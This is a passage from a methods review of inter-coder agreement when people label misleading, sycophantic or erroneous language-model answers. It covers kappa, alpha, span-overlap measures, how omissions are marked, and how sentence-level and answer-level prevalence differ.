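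The two lead authors then coded 150 of the chatbot's 4,200 replies, 51 with a planted pattern and 99 without. They read the replies in random order, each with the user message before it, and did not know which had a planted pattern. In 90.7% of cases, they agreed on whether a pattern was present (kappa = 0.78). Kappa for the specific pattern was 0.77.

Almost all of this agreement comes from the contrast between the two kinds of reply. Of the 51 replies with a planted pattern, both coders flagged 40, each flagged another 5 that the other cleared, and both cleared the last one. Kappa for these 51 alone would be about 0.06. It would be slightly negative for the other 99, where each coder flagged two replies but never the same one. Lopsided labels depress both values, so the low values do not show that the coders were careless. But the 0.78 is evidence only that the coders could tell replies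 with a blunt planted pattern from ordinary ones. The study gives no sign that they could agree on which of the 51 attempts to plant a pattern had failed.

The type of pattern also seems to matter, although the numbers are small. Both coders recognized harmful advice in all 12 replies that had it. Of the 8 cases in which the chatbot slipped in a topic, one coder chose the intended category in 5 and the other in 7.

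### Factual errors as a comparison

Coders' agreement on factual errors gives a rough idea of how well they can agree about model answers in general. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected answers from three small models to questions from three public test sets. One coder labeled 900 answers, and another independently labeled 300 of them.

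An answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific, checkable claim that was false. Coders started with the reference answer and could look up anything it did not settle. A single false detail made an answer wrong, such as adding that Paris was founded in 1887 after correctly naming it as the capital of France. An answer did not count as wrong just for being vague or incomplete.

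The coders agreed on 271 of the 300 answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88. Kappa was 0.83 for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 0.80 for TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia. It was 0.69 for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

The lower value for TruthfulQA is interesting because misconceptions are closer to misleading content than trivia are. Label frequency does not explain it, since the main coder found errors in about 30% of answers in both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. But the coders disagreed on only five more answers for TruthfulQA than for TriviaQA (14 and 9, out of 99 each). The confidence intervals, 0.54 to 0.82 for TruthfulQA and 0.62 to 0.94 for TriviaQA, overlap so much that the two sets may be equally hard to code.

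The codebook also removes much of what makes misleading answers hard to code, because a coder who follows it must pass an answer that is literally true but leaves out the decisive fact. Valjakka and colleagues therefore show that two people can apply a rule about false statements consistently, provided they have a reference answer and are allowed to check. We can infer little from their result about how the same two people would have coded paltering.

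### Possible reasons for the differences

Crowd workers agreed less (0.03 to 0.27) than researchers who coded their own material (mostly 0.36 to 0.78). Training could explain the gap, but co-authors also know each other well, which can inflate agreement. A lack of expertise does not always reduce agreement, either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three people without expert training relabel texts from earlier studies. Their labels did not differ systematically more from those of the original coders or subject specialists than from one another's. However, those texts were not model answers, and the labels did not concern whether readers were misled.

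The number of answers per coder could matter just as much. People who see a single answer have to decide how much vagueness or praise is too much without knowing what is normal. Suppose all coders would rank a large set of answers in the same order, from most to least misleading, but half of them flag the top fifth and the other half flag the top four fifths. Alpha would be only 0.40 despite the identical rankings. Coders who read the whole set can adjust their standards as they go, and a researcher can see whether one of them is stricter. Neither was possible in the study by Liang and colleagues. The 247 participants in *Inter-Agent Influence* also read few transcripts each, supplying 353 ratings in total.

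Scripting the material probably improves agreement only if it produces clear contrasts. It seems to help in *AI Watchdog* and in the pilot by Li, Barry and colleagues, where coders compared clear cases with clear non-cases. For *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model wrote false claims to match prescribed misinformation strategies, and three people judged whether each of 385 texts fitted its strategy. All three agreed on only 56.9% of the texts, and the paper describes the chance-corrected agreement as fair to low. It suggests that some texts combined several rhetorical cues and that the boundaries between strategies were unclear. Valjakka and colleagues, by contrast, reached 0.81 with unscripted answers.

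Label frequency explains some of the lowest values, but not most of them. It probably explains much of the low value for sycophancy in creative writing (0.111), and *Observational Equivalence* reports the same effect for four sets of texts with few positive labels. It cannot explain the alpha of 0.11 for paltering, where the majority votes were fairly evenly split. It also does not explain the values for the other habits in the creative-writing study. Tone policing was the rarest of the five habits and had the highest kappa, while anchoring was close to an even split and had a kappa of 0.385.

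Some of the results are also unstable because they rest on few items. In the more likely pattern for sycophancy in creative writing, the coders agreed on 17 of 24 outputs, and a single coder saw sycophancy in two of the other seven. If that coder had changed one of those two labels, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.30. Even with 150 replies, the 95% interval for *AI Watchdog* runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.89.

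### Comparisons that the data cannot support

None of these studies shows how much training improves agreement on misleading answers. The crowd workers read one or a few items each, while the researchers usually coded the whole set, so nobody can separate the effect of training from the effect of experience with the material. A direct test would have both groups code the same answers, with some of the crowd workers coding all of them.

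It is also unclear whether misleading content is harder to code than factual error, because no study in this group had the same people label the same answers for both. The kappa of 0.78 for planted dark patterns is close to the 0.81 for factual errors, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The alphas from Liang and colleagues are much lower, but their coders, instructions and answers were also different.

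The ranking of the four tactics is only partly reliable. With ten coders and 30 scenarios, the alpha of 0.11 for paltering has a margin of error of roughly ±0.10, so paltering may be no harder to code than empty rhetoric or unverified claims, at 0.18. The gap between 0.18 and the 0.03 for weasel words is less likely to be due to sampling error. The results for sycophancy cannot be ranked, because each study defined it differently and chose different material.

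The table gives the number of items behind each agreement figure, which can be smaller than the number in the whole study.

| Study | Unit | Coders | Label | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, main study | Whole answer (30) | 10 crowd workers per answer and tactic, one judgment each | Empty rhetoric; unverified claims; paltering; weasel words | Alpha 0.18; 0.18; 0.11; 0.03 |
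| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Whole transcript (53) | 2 crowd workers per transcript | Kinds of influence; correctness of a scorer's findings | Kappa 0.27; 0.14 |
| *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* | Whole text (385) | 3 per text, from a group of 6 | Fit with the prescribed strategy | Described as fair to low |
| Li, Qu and Chang | Model output in a writing session (24) | 3 authors | Sycophancy; tone policing | Fleiss' kappa 0.111; 0.630 |
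| Li, Barry and colleagues | Whole answer with the user's message (48) | 2 authors and 1 other person | Three conditions; final label of sycophancy | Alpha 0.46 to 0.72; 0.67 |
| Jain and colleagues | Whole answer (300) | 3 authors per answer | Any suggestion that the user did wrong | Not reported; at most about 0.50 |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | One chatbot reply (150) | 2 authors | Any dark pattern; which one | Kappa 0.78; 0.77 |
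| Valjakka and colleagues | Whole answer (300) | 2 coders | Factual error, all answers; TruthfulQA only | Cohen's kappa 0.81; 0.69 |

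## Marking the misleading passage

A label on a whole answer records that the answer misleads, but not which words do it. In span coding, coders mark the misleading passages and label each one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how models respond to users' false statements, and its coders marked the phrases that contradicted or endorsed the statement. Crowd workers then read some of the answers. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time when the answer contradicted it only indirectly, compared with 46.7% when the answer refuted it outright. A single "pushes back" label would have put both kinds of answer in the same category.

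This detail gives coders more ways to differ. They have to notice a passage, decide where it starts and ends, and name the tactic. Two coders may agree that the vacuum-cleaner answer misleads but mark different sentences. They may also mark the same sentence but include different words, or mark the same words but label them differently, one as weasel words and the other as an unverified claim.

### Why ordinary alpha does not fit

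Kappa and alpha need a list of items that both coders judged. Span coding has no such list, because coders create the items as they read. Campos, Sequeira and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ClaimPT*, where pairs of coders marked factual claims in Portuguese news articles. If only one coder marks a claim, the other coder's label for it is "no annotation". Campos and colleagues argue that including these blanks distorts alpha, while excluding them hides disagreement.

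Suppose two coders mark ten passages each, and eight of the passages are the same. Together they mark 12 different passages. Raw agreement is 8/12, or 0.67, but each coder marked 10 of the 12, so chance agreement is 0.72 and kappa is −0.20. Kappa is negative because the 12 passages include none that both coders left unmarked. If the researcher drops the four passages that only one coder marked, agreement is perfect. Neither result fairly describes two coders who mostly marked the same passages.

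Treating every word as an item would supply the missing list of items, but a coder who marks a ten-word passage makes one decision, and a word-by-word alpha would count it as ten. Long passages would dominate the result, and the sample would look much larger than it is.

### Scoring the overlap

The strictest comparison is exact match, which counts two spans as the same only if they start and end at the same points. Campos and colleagues relaxed it by letting the boundaries differ by up to four characters.

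Other measures give partial credit. If A is the set of words that one coder marked and B the set that the other marked, then

intersection over union = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

overlap F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of words that both coders marked, |A ∪ B| is the number that at least one marked, and |A| and |B| are the numbers that each coder marked. Intersection over union is also called the Jaccard index. F1 gives more weight to the shared words, so it is higher than intersection over union whenever the overlap is partial.

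In the earlier paraphrase, sentence 4 of the vacuum-cleaner answer is "Option C is great too, but at $302 it costs a bit more." It has 13 words, counting the price as one. Suppose one coder marks the whole sentence as paltering and the other marks only the eight words from "but" onward.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The spans start at different words | 0 |
| Intersection over union | 8 / 13 | 0.62 |
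| Overlap F1 | (2 × 8) / (13 + 8) | 0.76 |

The four-character tolerance would not help, because the two starting points are 23 characters apart. Some researchers instead count two spans as a match if their intersection over union exceeds a threshold. These coders agree completely at a threshold of 0.5 and not at all at 0.7.

Both formulas also work with passages in place of words. For the coders who shared eight of their ten passages, intersection over union is 8/12, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.80. Researchers should report whether they counted words or passages, because missing one long passage lowers the score more when they count words.

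Neither measure corrects for chance. If two coders each mark a random 5% of the words, their F1 will be about 0.05, but if each marks a random 60%, it will be about 0.60. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore well above chance when the marked passages are rare and short, but may be no better than chance when coders have highlighted most of the text.

### Alpha for unitizing and gamma

Two measures do correct for chance. Krippendorff's *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (2014) adapts alpha to spans, using "unitizing" to mean dividing a text into units. The formula is still α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but disagreement is now measured as a length of text.

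When two coders' spans overlap, their disagreement is the length that only one of them marked, plus the length of the overlap if the labels differ. A span that falls entirely in a stretch the other coder left blank adds twice its length. Dₒ is the average over all these cases, and stretches that both coders left blank do not count. For Dₑ, Krippendorff pairs every span with every other span, whoever marked it, and averages the disagreement over the ways in which the two could overlap:

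Dₑ = Σ(a² + b² + abδ) / Σ(a + b)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two spans, δ is 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they match, and the sums run over all pairs.

In Krippendorff's example, two observers mark nine spans between them. Two pairs of spans match perfectly, two pairs partly overlap and have different labels, and one span has no counterpart. The disagreements are 0, 0, 10, 23 and 6, which average 7.8. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is 15.24, so alpha is 0.488. Ignoring the labels raises alpha only to 0.515, so most of the disagreement is about where the spans are.

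Krippendorff also offers a version that scores the entire text, blanks included, which gives 0.343 for the same data. Because this version compares total lengths, it cannot reliably distinguish one long passage from two adjoining ones with the same label. The first version is therefore better for counting misleading passages.

Gamma, which dates from 2015, first pairs each coder's spans with the other's, or leaves spans unpaired, in whichever way makes the total disagreement lowest. An unpaired span adds 1 to the total. The disagreement within a pair depends on the labels and the positions. For the positions, gamma adds the distance between the two starts to the distance between the two ends, divides the sum by the combined length of the spans, and squares the result. For the two spans in sentence 4, this is (5/21)², or 0.06. Gamma is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the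 disagreement expected for random arrangements of the coders' spans.

Gamma therefore penalizes boundary differences much less than missed passages. The coder who started five words late in sentence 4 incurs 6% of the penalty for a span with no counterpart.

### Coders often miss passages

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early data set on model errors, shows how coder agreement differs between whole answers and spans. Six models from 2023 were given source material and asked to answer questions, summarize news or describe businesses. Two coders independently read the 17,790 answers and marked every passage that conflicted with the source material or went beyond it. Their labels were consistent for 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans.

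Coders who notice different errors in the same answer still agree that it contains an error, so agreement should be higher for answers than for spans. Chance does not explain the 91.8% agreement on answers. In the final data, 43.1% of answers contained at least one marked passage, and if each coder flagged about that share, kappa would be roughly 0.83. The same calculation is impossible for spans because the spans that both coders left unmarked cannot be counted. The 78.8% agreement on spans also depends on how much overlap counts as consistent.

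Agreement was much lower for propaganda, which is closer to misleading content than factual error is. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) hired professional coders to mark 18 techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear, in 451 articles. They had ruled out crowd workers because people in early experiments seldom recognized propaganda for views they shared. Two two-person teams each marked about half of the articles. Gamma between coders was 0.30 and 0.34 in the two teams for the spans alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match.

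The small drop suggests that coders disagreed mostly because only one of them had marked a passage, and seldom because they gave the same passage different labels. Each team then met with a third person, a consolidator, to discuss every passage and settle the final labels. They kept 5,921 of the 11,122 passages (53%) that only one coder had marked. These make up about four fifths of the 7,485 passages in the final corpus.

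Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that most disagreements arose because one coder had missed something. The teams kept 53% of the passages that only one coder had marked, which fits that conclusion, but after discussion they rejected the other 47%. The share they kept varied greatly between coders: it was 70% for one and 31% for another.

After the discussions, gamma ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 for spans alone and from 0.39 to 0.74 for spans and techniques together. These higher values compare each coder with the final labels, which that coder helped to settle, so they do not show that two coders working alone had become more consistent. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), which used a later version of the corpus with 14 techniques, reports an average gamma of 0.6 for the same kind of comparison.

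*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of about 0.54 for propaganda spans in both Arabic and English. Like the 0.6 from *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, this figure compares individual coders with consolidated labels, so it should be compared with the 0.6 rather than with the 0.30 to 0.34 between coders. Comparing it with the lower figures would wrongly suggest that coding had improved a great deal since 2019.

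In *ClaimPT*, noticing a claim was also harder than marking its limits. F1 between coders was 0.50 for finding a claim. When both had found the same claim, F1 was 0.76 for its wording, 0.80 for the person or organization that made it, and only 0.44 for the claim's object, the specific thing it was about, which takes more interpretation. Coders missed claims through carelessness, but also because they inconsistently applied a rule to leave out statements from sources that journalists consider inherently reliable, such as the World Health Organization.

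### Why agreement on pushback was higher

*Pushback in a Haystack* shows that agreement on spans can be much higher. Its coders marked four kinds of phrase: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise for the user's statement and confirmation of it. Two native speakers coded 200 lines in each of five languages. In English, F1 was 0.77 and gamma was 0.69, about twice the gamma for propaganda.

The study design made the phrases easier for coders to notice. In the answers that the crowd workers might see, pushback took up two or three lines out of an average of 47. Coders did not have to search for it. A language model first picked out lines likely to contain relevant phrases, and the team used these picks to help draw the sample. The coders then saw one line at a time, without the model's labels and with the rest of the answer in gray as context.

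The team also chose categories that coders could apply, starting with seven and merging or dropping those with unclear boundaries. Coders could not reliably recognize technical content that contradicted the user unless it came with a phrase such as "that is incorrect", so the codebook excludes content without one. The high agreement therefore applies to visible wording. Within that wording, indirect pushback was harder to identify than explicit refutation (English F1 of 0.71 versus 0.87).

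For the other four languages, gamma ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, but these coders had first seen the lead coder's labels on an English translation. They could change the labels and sometimes did, but because they started from shared suggestions, the English figures are the better guide to agreement between independent coders.

While the team was developing the codebook, many disagreements arose because one coder had overlooked a phrase that they later accepted as valid. Something similar happened with the propaganda corpus. An easy remedy may be for each coder to review, after the first round, the passages that only the other had marked. Coders may accept whatever they are shown, like the participants in the follow-up by Liang and colleagues, but mixing in some passages that neither coder had marked would reveal this. Agreement figures should still come from the first round.

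### Where a passage starts and ends

Small differences in span boundaries can lower agreement even when coders have found the same thing. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) mentions this problem in explaining an average F1 of 0.63 between coders of Indian news. That average comes from only 20 articles with 46 spans, and the sample deliberately included ambiguous cases.

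A codebook can reduce these differences with a rule about how much text to mark. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) asked coders to mark the smallest spans that would have to change for a model's response to match its source. One response changed a forecast of six to nine hurricanes to "six to 11 hurricanes". Only "11" has to change, so coders who follow the rule should mark only that number.

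The rule is less helpful when more than one small change would correct a sentence. Niu and colleagues include a model's answer about ultrasound scans during pregnancy. According to the source, scans between 20 and 32 weeks give good pictures, and scans between 24 and 30 weeks give the best ones. The model recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the published label covers all 11 words. Under the minimal rule, one coder might mark the two numbers, while another might mark only "best", since changing it to "good" would also make the sentence accurate. Their labels would not overlap, even though both coders had found the same error.

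CH-Wang and colleagues had three people code every response, then merged their spans by keeping each token (a word or part of a word) that at least two coders had marked. Before merging, Fleiss' kappa for whether a response contained any unsupported passage was between 0.39 and 0.55 across three tasks, so coders often disagreed about whether there was anything to mark.

A vote on each word can produce a result that none of the coders intended. In sentence 4 of the vacuum-cleaner answer, suppose one coder marks "great too", another "$302" and the third "a bit more". All three consider the sentence misleading, but no word has two votes, so the merged version has no span. If the coder who marked "$302" marks the whole sentence instead, "great too" and "a bit more" have two votes each, and the merged version has two spans although every coder marked one. Researchers can avoid both outcomes by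 first taking a vote on whether the sentence contains a misleading passage, then deciding where the passage starts and ends.

Counts also depend on the rules for splitting sentences and marking repetition. Under the pushback codebook, a sentence saying that some may support a claim while others dispute it contains two spans, one of confirmation and one of pushback. Da San Martino and colleagues had coders mark both the original and the repeated wording when an article used repetition, which they note inflated the count for that technique. The vacuum-cleaner answer states twice that option B "may meet" the requirement, so a coder would record two cases of weasel words if marking every occurrence but only one if marking each tactic once.

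### An omission has no span

These methods all depend on the misleading part being in the text. When an answer misleads by leaving something out, the smallest correction is often an insertion. Sentence 4 would no longer mislead if it added that option C has the filter the shopper asked for. None of its existing words would need to change, so the minimal rule produces an empty span.

The published schemes largely avoid the problem of marking omissions. All four error types in *RAGTruth* describe something the model wrote, either a conflict with the source or an unsupported addition. Da San Martino and colleagues excluded card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favor one side, because coders would have had to consult outside sources to detect it. The agreement figures for these schemes therefore provide little evidence of how well coders would mark an omission.

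A codebook for misleading answers needs a rule for such cases. The table applies several possible rules to the vacuum-cleaner answer, which leaves out three relevant facts from the product list: option A has the filter, option C has it, and the list does not specify the filter type for option B. The table starts from the four spans that do not depend on an omission.

| Where coders record an omission | Marks in this answer | Main difficulty |
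|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4 spans | The count leaves out the most harmful tactic |
| On the sentence that the missing fact would correct | 5 spans | Some missing facts have no matching sentence |
| At the point where the missing fact belongs | 4 spans and 3 insertion points | Insertion points have no length, so overlap is undefined |
| On the missing fact in the source material | 4 spans and 3 facts | The count depends on how finely the source divides its facts |
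| On the answer as a whole | 4 spans and 1 answer label | Coders may have different omissions in mind |

Marking the sentence is the easiest rule to add to an ordinary span scheme, and it produces the five spans counted earlier. But it is unreliable when the missing fact could correct several sentences. One coder may attach option C's filter to sentence 4, which mentions option C, while another attaches it to sentence 5, which recommends option B instead. The rule also misses option A, which the answer never mentions. The missing information about option B's filter belongs with "may meet", which already has a label, so it increases the count only if the codebook allows two labels on the same words.

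Unlike the other rules, marking facts in the source gives both coders the same list to judge. For each fact, they can answer yes or no to whether the model left it out and whether a reader would need it, so ordinary kappa and alpha work again. The method requires a list of the facts available to the model, which Liang and colleagues had for their shop and Giannouris and colleagues had for their scenarios. The list should be final before coding starts, because splitting one fact into two can turn one omission into two.

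For open questions, where no such list exists, labeling the whole answer is more practical. Coders should also write down the missing fact in a few words. Otherwise, the data could show two coders agreeing on an omission when one meant the filter and the other meant the short battery life.

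## How counting sentences or whole answers changes prevalence

Coding by sentence avoids the boundary disputes of span coding, but it produces a much lower prevalence than coding by answer. The vacuum-cleaner answer was 67% misleading by sentence and 100% by answer, and the gap is usually wider in longer texts. Two studies of the same model could both be right if one reports that 3% of its sentences are misleading and the other reports that 46% of its answers are.

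### From a sentence rate to an answer rate

Suppose that every answer has n sentences, and that each sentence is misleading with probability p, independently of the others. All n sentences are then sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share of answers with at least one misleading sentence is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 3% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

Independence is rarely realistic. A model that favors option B in one sentence will probably favor it in the next, and in the vacuum-cleaner answer four of the six sentences were misleading. Grouping of this kind lowers the answer rate. A hundred answers of 20 sentences contain 2,000 sentences, of which 3%, or 60, are misleading. If these come four to an affected answer, only 15 answers are affected, or 15%. In general,

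answer rate = np / k

where k is the average number of misleading sentences in the answers that have any. This formula holds for any pattern, and if answers vary in length, n is simply the average. Independence is the special case in which k is about 1.3 for these values of n and p.

| Sentences per answer | Answer rate if sentences are independent | Answer rate if misleading sentences come in fours |
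|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 46% | 15% |
| 40 | 70% | 30% |

The sentence rate is 3% in every row. For 20-sentence answers, the answer rate could be as low as 3%, if every sentence in the affected answers is misleading, or as high as 60%, if no answer has more than one misleading sentence. The answer rate can therefore be higher than it would be if misleading sentences occurred independently. For example, if the only misleading sentence in each 20-sentence answer is the same unsupported promise at the end, the sentence rate is 5% and the answer rate is 100%.

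The grouping can be strong in news articles. For *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had coders label sentences that use time to persuade, for instance by contrasting a city's booming past with its present decline. Such framing is not necessarily misleading, but like much misleading content it depends on emphasis more than on false statements. Coders found it in 2,365 of 20,659 sentences (11.4%) and in 335 of 458 articles (73%). The average article had 45 sentences. If framed sentences occurred independently, an article of that length would have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one. Differences in length cannot explain the gap, because even a 15-sentence article would have an 84% chance. The affected articles had about seven framed sentences each.

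The same data show that an answer rate can hide a large difference. English articles had 7.3 framed sentences on average and German ones 2.8, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. But 83% of the English articles and 62% of the German ones had at least one, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. Once most texts have one framed sentence, further ones hardly change the article rate. (Neither rate describes news in general, since Mahmoud and colleagues deliberately included extra opinion pieces.)

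Researchers who code a random sample of sentences can estimate p but usually not k. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied conversations in which a model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They split the model's messages into sentences and drew 300 at random for people to code. The 176 coders, recruited through Prolific, each labeled 20 sentences after three practice rounds with feedback. Coders could label a sentence with more than one of seven persuasion strategies. Between 9 and 11 people read each sentence, and a majority vote decided its labels.

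By these votes, a third of the sentences used facts or logic, and 7% argued that conspiracy theories do harm. The share of conversations that included such an argument depends on how those sentences were distributed. If they occurred independently, a conversation with 30 sentences from the model would have an 89% chance of containing at least one, but the chance would be far lower if they were strongly grouped in certain conversations. Researchers can't estimate this share from the 300 sentences, because coders saw only scattered sentences from each conversation. To measure both rates, a researcher needs coders to label every sentence in a sample of whole answers.

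(The strategies are not forms of deception, and the paper's kappa of 0.62 compares the majority vote with a language model that labeled the remaining sentences. It does not measure how well the coders agreed with one another.)

### Longer answers and changes of rank

If one misleading sentence is enough to make an answer count as misleading, longer answers have more chances to count as misleading. The ranking of two models can therefore reverse when the unit changes from sentences to whole answers. This can happen, for example, if model A writes short answers, model B writes long ones, and their misleading sentences occur independently.

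| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per answer | 8 | 30 |
| Share of sentences that mislead | 5% | 2% |
| Misleading sentences per answer | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of answers with at least one | 34% | 45% |

Model B has a lower rate of misleading sentences than model A but a higher rate of answers that contain at least one. Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different uses. Someone who asks one question and reads the whole reply is more likely to see a misleading sentence with model B. Someone who needs about 30 sentences of information would have to ask model A four questions, and would then have an 81% chance of seeing one. The ranking by answer also depends on how the misleading sentences are distributed. If model B's were grouped three to an answer, only 20% of its answers would be affected, and it would be better by both measures.

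A sentence rate has the opposite weakness, because harmless padding lowers it. If model A added eight sentences of pleasantries to every answer, its sentence rate would halve to 2.5%, although readers would see as many misleading sentences as before. The answer rate would stay at 34%.

*RAGTruth*, a data set in which coders marked passages that the source material did not support, allows a comparison with real answers. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used an "any span" rule for the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, counting an answer as affected if it contained at least one marked passage of any type. This gave 1,706 affected answers out of 5,767 (29.6%). The rates for these 2023 models are a poor guide to current ones, but the effect of changing the unit does not depend on the models' age. The last two columns of the table use the original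 counts by Niu and colleagues, which include 167 answers that Shen's version leaves out.

| Model | Answers with any marked passage | Marked passages per 100 words | Marked passages per affected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 0.59 | 2.0 |

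Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had the same number of marked passages per 100 words, but many more of Llama-2-7B's answers contained at least one, probably because its answers were longer. The published densities imply that Llama-2-7B's answers averaged about 170 words and Mistral-7B's about 100.

In the original counts, the ranking of Mistral and Llama-2-13B depends on the unit. Each model answered 989 questions, and Llama-2-13B had more affected answers (399 to Mistral's 378) but fewer marked passages per 100 words. Shen's version has 50 fewer Mistral answers and 5 fewer from Llama-2-13B, which is enough to bring the two models level. When models are this close, the choice of answers to exclude can matter as much as the choice of unit.

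A clearer reversal appears when Niu and colleagues add the news summaries and business descriptions. Over all 2,965 tasks, Mistral had more affected answers than Llama-2-13B (1,953 to 1,677) but fewer marked passages (3,562 to 3,799), because Llama-2-13B's affected answers averaged 2.3 marked passages each and Mistral's averaged 1.8.

As Shen acknowledges, the "any span" rule also ignores the severity and type of each passage. An answer with one doubtful inference counts the same as an answer with five invented facts. The coders also marked details that were probably true but missing from the source, and one such detail is enough for an answer to count as affected.

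Longer answers have more sentences that could mislead, and their later sentences may also be more likely to do so. In *RAGTruth*, unsupported passages were more common toward the end of answers to questions and of news summaries. If misleading sentences follow the same pattern, p rises as an answer goes on, and a formula with a constant p will understate the disadvantage of long answers. Coding only the first few sentences to save time would then understate prevalence too.

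### How false alarms add up

Coders sometimes flag a sentence that is not misleading. If they do so for 1% of such sentences, independently, they will flag at least one sentence in about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) of 20-sentence answers that contain nothing misleading. The figure is 10% for 10-sentence answers and 33% for 40-sentence answers. Two models that never mislead could therefore differ by about 23 percentage points in the share of answers flagged, merely because one writes answers four times as long.

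The same mistakes distort a sentence rate much less than an answer rate. In the earlier example, 15% of the 20-sentence answers are affected, with four misleading sentences in each. If coders catch every misleading sentence but also flag 1% of the others, the measured sentence rate rises from 3% to 4%, while the measured answer rate doubles from 15% to 30%. To keep the share of sound answers wrongly flagged below 5%, coders could wrongly flag only about one sound sentence in 390.

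In practice the effect may be smaller. A coder who wrongly objects to one of a model's habits, such as closing with an offer of more help, will often object several times in the same answer, and those errors mislabel only that one answer. But if the model has that habit in every answer, one misunderstood rule can bring the share of answers labeled misleading to 100%.

Requiring two flagged sentences sharply reduces false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per sentence, coders would wrongly flag only 1.7% of sound 20-sentence answers. But the stricter rule excludes every answer with a single misleading sentence, and one can be enough to mislead. In the vacuum-cleaner answer, only the remark about option C was paltering. The rule also lowers the answer rate by an amount that depends on whether misleading sentences cluster. With a true sentence rate of 3%, the answer rate falls from 46% to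 12% if misleading sentences occur independently, but stays at 15% if they come in fours.

Missed sentences, by contrast, lower the measured share of misleading answers. Coders who catch 70% of misleading sentences will miss 30% of the answers that have only one, but less than 1% of the answers that have four. Misses therefore have fairly little effect on an answer rate built from sentence labels when misleading sentences come in groups, but false alarms can inflate it when answers are long. Having a second coder check every answer that depends on a single flagged sentence would be an easy precaution, because one mistake there decides the label. Researchers can also correct a rate for known coder error, but they need separate error rates for sentences and for answers.

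### Why merging sentences changes agreement

A researcher can turn sentence labels into answer labels by taking their union, which means flagging every answer in which a coder flagged any sentence. Agreement often rises, as it did from spans to answers in *RAGTruth*, but it can also fall. The table shows two invented pairs of coders. Each coder read 100 answers of 20 sentences each.

| Pattern | Cohen's kappa by sentence | Cohen's kappa by answer |
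|---|---|---|
| Both coders flag one sentence in each of the same 50 answers, but choose the same sentence in only 10 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Both coders flag the same 60 sentences in 15 answers, and each also flags one stray sentence in 10 other answers, never the same ones | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The first pair of coders agree on which answers are misleading but not on why. The second pair disagree on only 20 of 2,000 sentences, but those disagreements affect 20 of the 100 answers when sentence labels are merged into answer labels.

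Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement on both sentences and whole articles. Two to four coders read each of about 50 articles per language, and each coder's article labels were the union of that coder's sentence labels. The codebook has eight kinds of temporal framing, called frames, including urgency, nostalgia and a contrast between then and now. The last row of the table gives the overlap F1 for the coders' sets of frames, leaving out items without framing.

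| Measure | English: sentences | English: articles | German: sentences | German: articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, any temporal framing | 0.605 | 0.679 | 0.720 | 0.802 |
| Alpha, average of the eight frames | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.588 | 0.692 |
| F1, sets of frames | 0.402 | 0.761 | 0.443 | 0.710 |

Every summary figure is higher for articles than for sentences. One reason may be the rule for framing that spans several sentences. If one sentence describes an agency's decades of slow paperwork and the next describes its fast digital service, coders should label only the second, where the contrast becomes explicit. A coder who labels the first instead will disagree with a coder who followed the rule on both sentences, but not on the article as a whole.

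Agreement fell in four of the 16 comparisons (eight frames in two languages). The largest fall was in English for temporal anchoring, which means presenting a current issue through a past event, as in "a post-9/11 world". Its alpha dropped from 0.590 to 0.432. Stray labels could have caused this, as in the second invented pair, but with only about 50 articles per language, the drop could also be chance. The modest rises in the first row could also be chance.

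Two coders of the English articles could agree that an article contains temporal framing while disagreeing widely about how much, so the higher article figures do not prove that coders noticed the same things. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared how many sentences each coder labeled per article. In English, coders differed by an average of 5.7 sentences, a large gap given that the average English article has 7.3 framed sentences. The rank correlation between their counts was 0.58 (1 would mean that they put the articles in exactly the same order). German coders came closer, with an average difference of 2.4 sentences and a correlation of 0.84.

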